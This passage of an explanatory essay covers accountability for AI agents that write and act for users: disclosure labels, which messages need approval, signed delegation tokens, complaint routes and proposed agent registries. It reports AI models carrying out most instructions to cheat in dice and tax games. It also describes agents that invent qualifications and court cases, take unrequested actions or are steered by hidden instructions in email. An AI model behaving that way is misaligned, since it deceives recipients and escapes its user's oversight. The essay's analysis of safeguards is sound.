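American disability law has dealt with a similar problem. People who are deaf or have speech disabilities can make calls through a relay service, whose operator passes on their words, and businesses sometimes hang up on those calls too. Federal rules require businesses open to the public to answer relay calls like any others, so the operator doesn't have to hide. Nobody seems to have extended this protection to AI agents, and the comparison isn't perfect because a relay operator passes on the caller's own words while an agent chooses its own. Still, a duty to take the call would help the man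 more than permission to conceal the agent, because the concealment would fail as soon as the landlord became suspicious.

Much assistive software needs no label. The European guidelines exclude automated translation, transcription and text completion from Article 50(1). If a woman writes a letter to her landlord in Polish and has software translate it, she is still the one speaking.

The guidelines are harder to defend where they require the agent to name the person it represents. A human can ring a letting agency and ask about rents without giving her name. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may badly need to do the same, and the guidelines have no express exception for her agent. At that stage, it would be enough for the agent to say, "I am an AI calling for someone who is looking for a flat." Her name matters once she wants to sign a lease, because the agency then needs someone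 it can hold to the agreement.

Dana had no such reason for silence, since she had nothing about herself to hide from her client. She had never thought about telling him that she was using an agent. Most undisclosed AI messages probably come about this way, so a label that the developer switches on by default would reach more recipients than requiring users like her to disclose the agent.

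## What should the user approve, and how can the recipient check it?

Before the agent sends a message, the user should approve it if it states a fact the recipient will act on, commits her to something or starts a formal process. The agent shouldn't ask her to approve every message, because people soon stop reading the prompts. With the right technology, a recipient could check that a particular person authorised an agent to write to him. This wouldn't show him whether the message is true, so he also needs a way to reach a human and dispute it.

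### Do people stay honest when they delegate?

Dana never wanted her agent to invent a qualification, but some users may welcome a false statement as long as they don't have to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a dice game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and, for each roll, earned the reported number in cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. Among those who used the program, honesty depended heavily on how they instructed it.

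| How the participant gave instructions | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No program: the participant reported the rolls | Reporting every roll accurately | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | Rules that matched the rolls | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end | About 15% |

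This experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, gave nearly the same results among those who chose to delegate.

The dial result probably exaggerates the dishonesty, because six of the dial's seven settings counted as cheating, including the one next to full accuracy. However, the main findings held when the researchers instead measured how much the reports overstated the rolls. They hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75%, because people who write rules have to spell out each false report. Handing over the reporting seems to make lying easier even when the instructions are explicit.

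In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from an AI than from a human. In this dice game and a similar game about declaring income for tax, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although the experimenters paid them to comply. AI models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the dice game and 60% in the tax game.

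These models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. The dial result doesn't have this problem because it reflects only what people chose.

The instruction "Get me as many interviews as possible" works much like the dial. An applicant who hopes for some exaggeration can give it and later say, as Dana truthfully can, that she never asked for a lie. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance. A job-application agent could ask the user directly whether she is a certified public accountant, rather than infer it from her CV, so that a false "yes" would clearly be her own lie.

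### Do users read what they approve?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless actions, so this figure alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test that, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

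Anthropic was defending its decision to replace prompts with that check. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, so Dana might be more careful when reading an email to a client. The 89% also applies to dangerous commands, not wrong refund figures. In October Anthropic said it would make the check the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three paid plans. Many users will therefore see fewer prompts even if, unlike Dana, they never turn them off.

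Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like Dana. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that she was travelling. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated review didn't let through. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

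Standing rules gave the weakest protection. The group that used them blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with automated review. Participants in the standing-rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

It isn't clear why. The most cautious people may have chosen "never", so that only the more relaxed ones got prompts, but that can't explain the result for the public post about travelling. Of the 35 people with standing rules, 31 got the prompt and 15 approved it. Even if the other four had also been asked and had all refused, the approval rate would have been 43%, about twice the 21% in the group that decided on everything. People may feel protected once they have set a rule. Yan also assigned some late recruits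 to the standing-rules group without randomising, which could account for part of the difference.

Approving an action the user didn't request isn't always a mistake. In each group, between 84% and 100% of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they liked the idea. Legally, a user who approves such a call has given actual authority for it, even if she never thought of it herself.

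The prompts themselves are often at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. A prompt that reads "Send this reply to your client?" without showing the $3,800 has the same defect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners' monitoring also varies with how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have.

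### Which messages should wait?

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic review they could neither understand nor control. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action that needed permission. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions for that browser.

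Dana's three messages show what each form of consent would catch.

| Message | Approve every message | Standing permission within limits | Approve only consequential messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job application with a false qualification | She sees it but may miss one ticked box | Goes out, because she allowed job applications | Waits, because it declares facts about her |
| Small-claims filing with an invented case | She notices the lawsuit but probably not the fake case | Stopped, if the limits exclude courts | Waits, because it starts a formal process |
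| Email promising a $3,800 refund | She may approve a plausible figure | Goes out, unless the limits exclude amounts of money | Waits, if the agent recognises that the figure matters |

Approval works best for things the user already knows. Dana knows that she isn't a certified public accountant and that she didn't mean to sue anybody. She doesn't know from memory whether a court decision exists or what her client's refund should be, so she could read both messages and still approve them. A useful prompt would list the claims that need checking and the source of each, such as "Refund of $3,800, calculated from these four documents."

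Limits also have to hold when the agent misunderstands them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to rely on alone. It recommends having an AI translate them into precise rules about which files, websites and tools the agent can use. The user approves the rules, and ordinary software enforces them. Dana's agent could not have filed a claim if the software had blocked the court's website.

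The translation can go wrong too. Yan had an AI classify tools by what they do, such as spending or deleting, and then simulated a rule against each kind of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. For some risks, a cruder rule is more reliable. For example, an ordinary program can hold any email that contains a dollar sign without understanding the email.

Approving only consequential messages seems the best of the three for most users, if simple rules decide which ones wait for approval. If Dana's agent sends forty emails a day, reading them all at a minute each would take her forty minutes. If only four contain an amount, a deadline or a claim about her qualifications, she can spend three minutes on each of those and finish in twelve. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3%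 of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must exist because plans contain more to disagree with. But Yan's standing-rules group also got fewer prompts and was no more careful with them, so reducing the number of prompts won't help unless the remaining ones show the user what to check.

### How a delegation record works

Dana gives her approval on her own computer, where the recipient can't see it. A *delegation record* would give him evidence of it. This is a signed digital statement that a particular agent may do certain things for a particular person. South and colleagues base their version on OpenID Connect, the kind of system behind "Sign in with Google" buttons, and on OAuth 2.0, which lets one service use a person's account on another without learning the password.

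Suppose Dana again sends an agent to buy a laptop from Marco, the repair-shop owner, for at most $500. The record would work like this:

1. Dana logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a *token*, a small signed file confirming who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent has its own token, with an identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and can't do.
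3. She creates a *delegation token* that refers to both of the others. It states the agent's *scope*, here one used laptop for at most $500, and an expiry time, such as Friday at 6 p.m.
4. She signs the delegation token with a secret cryptographic key. If anyone later changes $500 to $700, the signature no longer matches.
5. The agent presents the token to Marco. His software checks the signature, confirms both identities with the provider, and compares the offer with the scope and expiry time.
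6. If Dana changes her mind before Friday, she revokes the token. Marco's software has to check for this when he makes the deal, because the copy he already has will look unchanged.
7. Marco's software logs the transaction and the permission behind it, so that both sides can later establish what the agent did.

Dana was probably bound when her agent accepted $700 without such a record. If Marco's software had been able to check one, it would have rejected the deal. But the record would also show Marco that Dana will go up to $500, so he would have little reason to accept $450. The token could hide the limit and let his software check only whether a given price is acceptable, but he could still find the limit by checking several prices.

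The signature proves little if the agent can use Dana's key. An agent that works inside her browser and has her saved passwords might be able to extend its own permission. The key would be safer behind something the agent can't operate, such as the fingerprint reader on her phone.

Checking permission is harder when one agent passes work to another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes an extension under which an agent can't pass on more permission than it received, and the receiving system must check every link in the chain. *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format that carries such a chain in verifiable form. When developers apply OAuth to agents unchanged, an agent either reuses the user's own token or holds a key with very broad access. If it reuses the user's token, the recipient sees only the user, much as Dana's client saw only her email address.

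Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, offers a more concrete model. A buyer who is present signs a record, called a *mandate*, of the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit, and the agent buys within them. The same distinction could apply to email. If Dana signed the final text, her client would know that she had approved those words. If she signed only a general permission, he would know that the agent was allowed to write to him, but not that she had seen the $3,800.

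The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, is still working on basic questions about agent identity. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. According to a conference session page, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew over 600 formal responses and NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject, and the second is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The concept paper is about identity inside large organisations, so the project may at first do little for a shop owner who receives an email from a stranger's agent.

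### What a valid credential cannot prove

Dana's false job application could pass all of these checks. She is a real person, she authorised the agent to apply for jobs, and the permission had not expired or been revoked. The employer would have strong proof of who sent the application, but no evidence that she is a certified public accountant.

A valid delegation token doesn't show that Dana read the message or would have agreed with it. It also doesn't rule out outside interference, since someone could hide instructions in an email to Dana and trick her agent into sending something harmful that is still within the token's scope. Even the proof of identity is only as good as the provider's checks, and an email account is much weaker evidence of who somebody is than a passport.

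Recipients may read more into a credential than it proves. If Dana's email had arrived with a tick and the words "verified sender", her client might have paid the deposit on the car even sooner.

Other credentials can establish particular facts, if someone who knows the fact signs them. South and colleagues discuss *verifiable credentials*, in which an issuer signs a claim about someone and the recipient checks the signature. A state licensing board could issue one to each certified public accountant. An employer that asked for one would have discovered the agent's mistake at once, because Dana couldn't supply it. No issuer could vouch for the refund until someone had calculated it correctly. To check the invented court decision, someone would have to search a legal database and read the results.

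A delegation record would therefore help the recipient more with attribution than with accuracy. If Dana denied sending the message, her client could use the record to show that she had authorised the agent to write to him. But he would still have to find out for himself that the refund was $1,300.

### How can the recipient challenge a message?

A recipient who doubts a message needs to know what happened, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. Public descriptions of agents rarely explain this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 documents, including 46 research papers; the rest are mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The sample isn't representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough detail about how agents operate.

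Of the 63 documents, 30 clearly showed effects on third parties. Only one of the 63 clearly described a way for people to challenge an action, and it was a general work on designing AI that people can contest, not a description of an agent. So at least 29 of the 30 had no clear route for the third party to object. Those 30 also rarely described notifying the people affected. Across the sample, 37 documents clearly described how the system records an agent's actions, but just two described a way to repair the results.

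The figures are better evidence of what developers and researchers write about than of whether deployed agents have complaint procedures. A research paper about an agent's abilities has no particular reason to describe a complaint procedure, and a company may keep its own in a customer-service manual. One person did the main coding, and the study reports no independent check of it. Developers and researchers write mostly about how to record an agent's actions, and these records mainly help the people who built the agent. Dana's client can't see her agent's log and may not know it exists.

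Replying to the message may not help him. Suppose he writes, "Are you sure about the $3,800?" If the agent is still answering Dana's mail, it may consult the same documents and wrongly confirm the figure. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checker which relies on the same model and evidence as the agent can miss the same errors. A challenge should therefore stop the agent from replying and go to a human. Dana could set a rule that holds any reply to a message in which a client questions a fact. She could also end every email with a phone number that the agent doesn't answer.

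A larger business needs a more formal process. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each action an identifier that people outside the company can use. A customer could quote the identifier to learn what the agent did to his account, on what authority, and who will review his complaint. He shouldn't need access to the company's software or the employee's original instructions. The company would also have to keep the evidence long enough for him to discover the problem.

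The log can then help people who never complained. If Dana found that her agent had misread one line of a tax table, she could search the log for every other client who received a figure based on that line, and might reach some of them before they spend the money. The man who has already lost his deposit could use the log as evidence that nobody had read the email before it was sent.

### Should agents have to register?

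A delegation record is voluntary, so it won't identify an operator who prefers to stay anonymous, like the one whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry that would tie every AI agent to at least one identified legal person. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), each agent would come with machine-readable legal terms, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. They discuss making registration a condition of economic participation and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

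AULA is a proposal, and the paper lists empirical testing as an open question. The paper overstates the need for a registry in ordinary cases. Dana's client knows whose email account the message came from, and existing law generally treats the message as Dana's. The paper's warning that existing legal processes will be overwhelmingly inadequate to trace who is liable for an agent's actions is more convincing for anonymous agents, and for long chains in which several companies' agents pass work to each other. Even there, the registry would work only if websites and businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents, because anyone can run one privately.

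Registration would also expose a lot about people's lives. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could track a user's agent across every service it contacts. A log of Dana's agent might show that she was looking for another job, chasing debts and writing to a doctor, and a thief or an abusive partner could learn all of this from one source. The provider could reduce the risk by giving each recipient a different pseudonym for her, though South and colleagues note that such protections complicate the system. Better accountability records could also mean more surveillance of employees, and Shi and DiFranzo recommend limiting who can see the records and how long companies keep them.

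A compulsory registry would exclude some people. Someone without current identity documents might be unable to register, and so couldn't use an agent to apply for housing or answer an eviction notice. If a large technology company confirmed a user's identity and then suspended her account, perhaps by mistake, her agent could lose access to every other service at once. Volunteers who build free agents might also struggle with the paperwork, which would favour large developers.

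A pseudonymous registry would meet some of these objections. The recipient would see only a code, and the registry would identify the person behind the code if a court ordered it to. Shambaugh could then have found out whom to sue, and an agent asking about rents for a woman who is leaving a violent husband wouldn't have to give her name. But she would still have to trust the registry with her name, and hackers would want to steal the list.

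Registration would add little for most everyday messages. A restaurant that takes a booking from an agent can ask for a phone number or a deposit, as it might with a human caller. The case for compulsory identification is stronger where an agent can harm people who never chose to deal with it, for example by publishing accusations about them. Even then, the rule could apply to the account that publishes them, without requiring every agent in the country to register.
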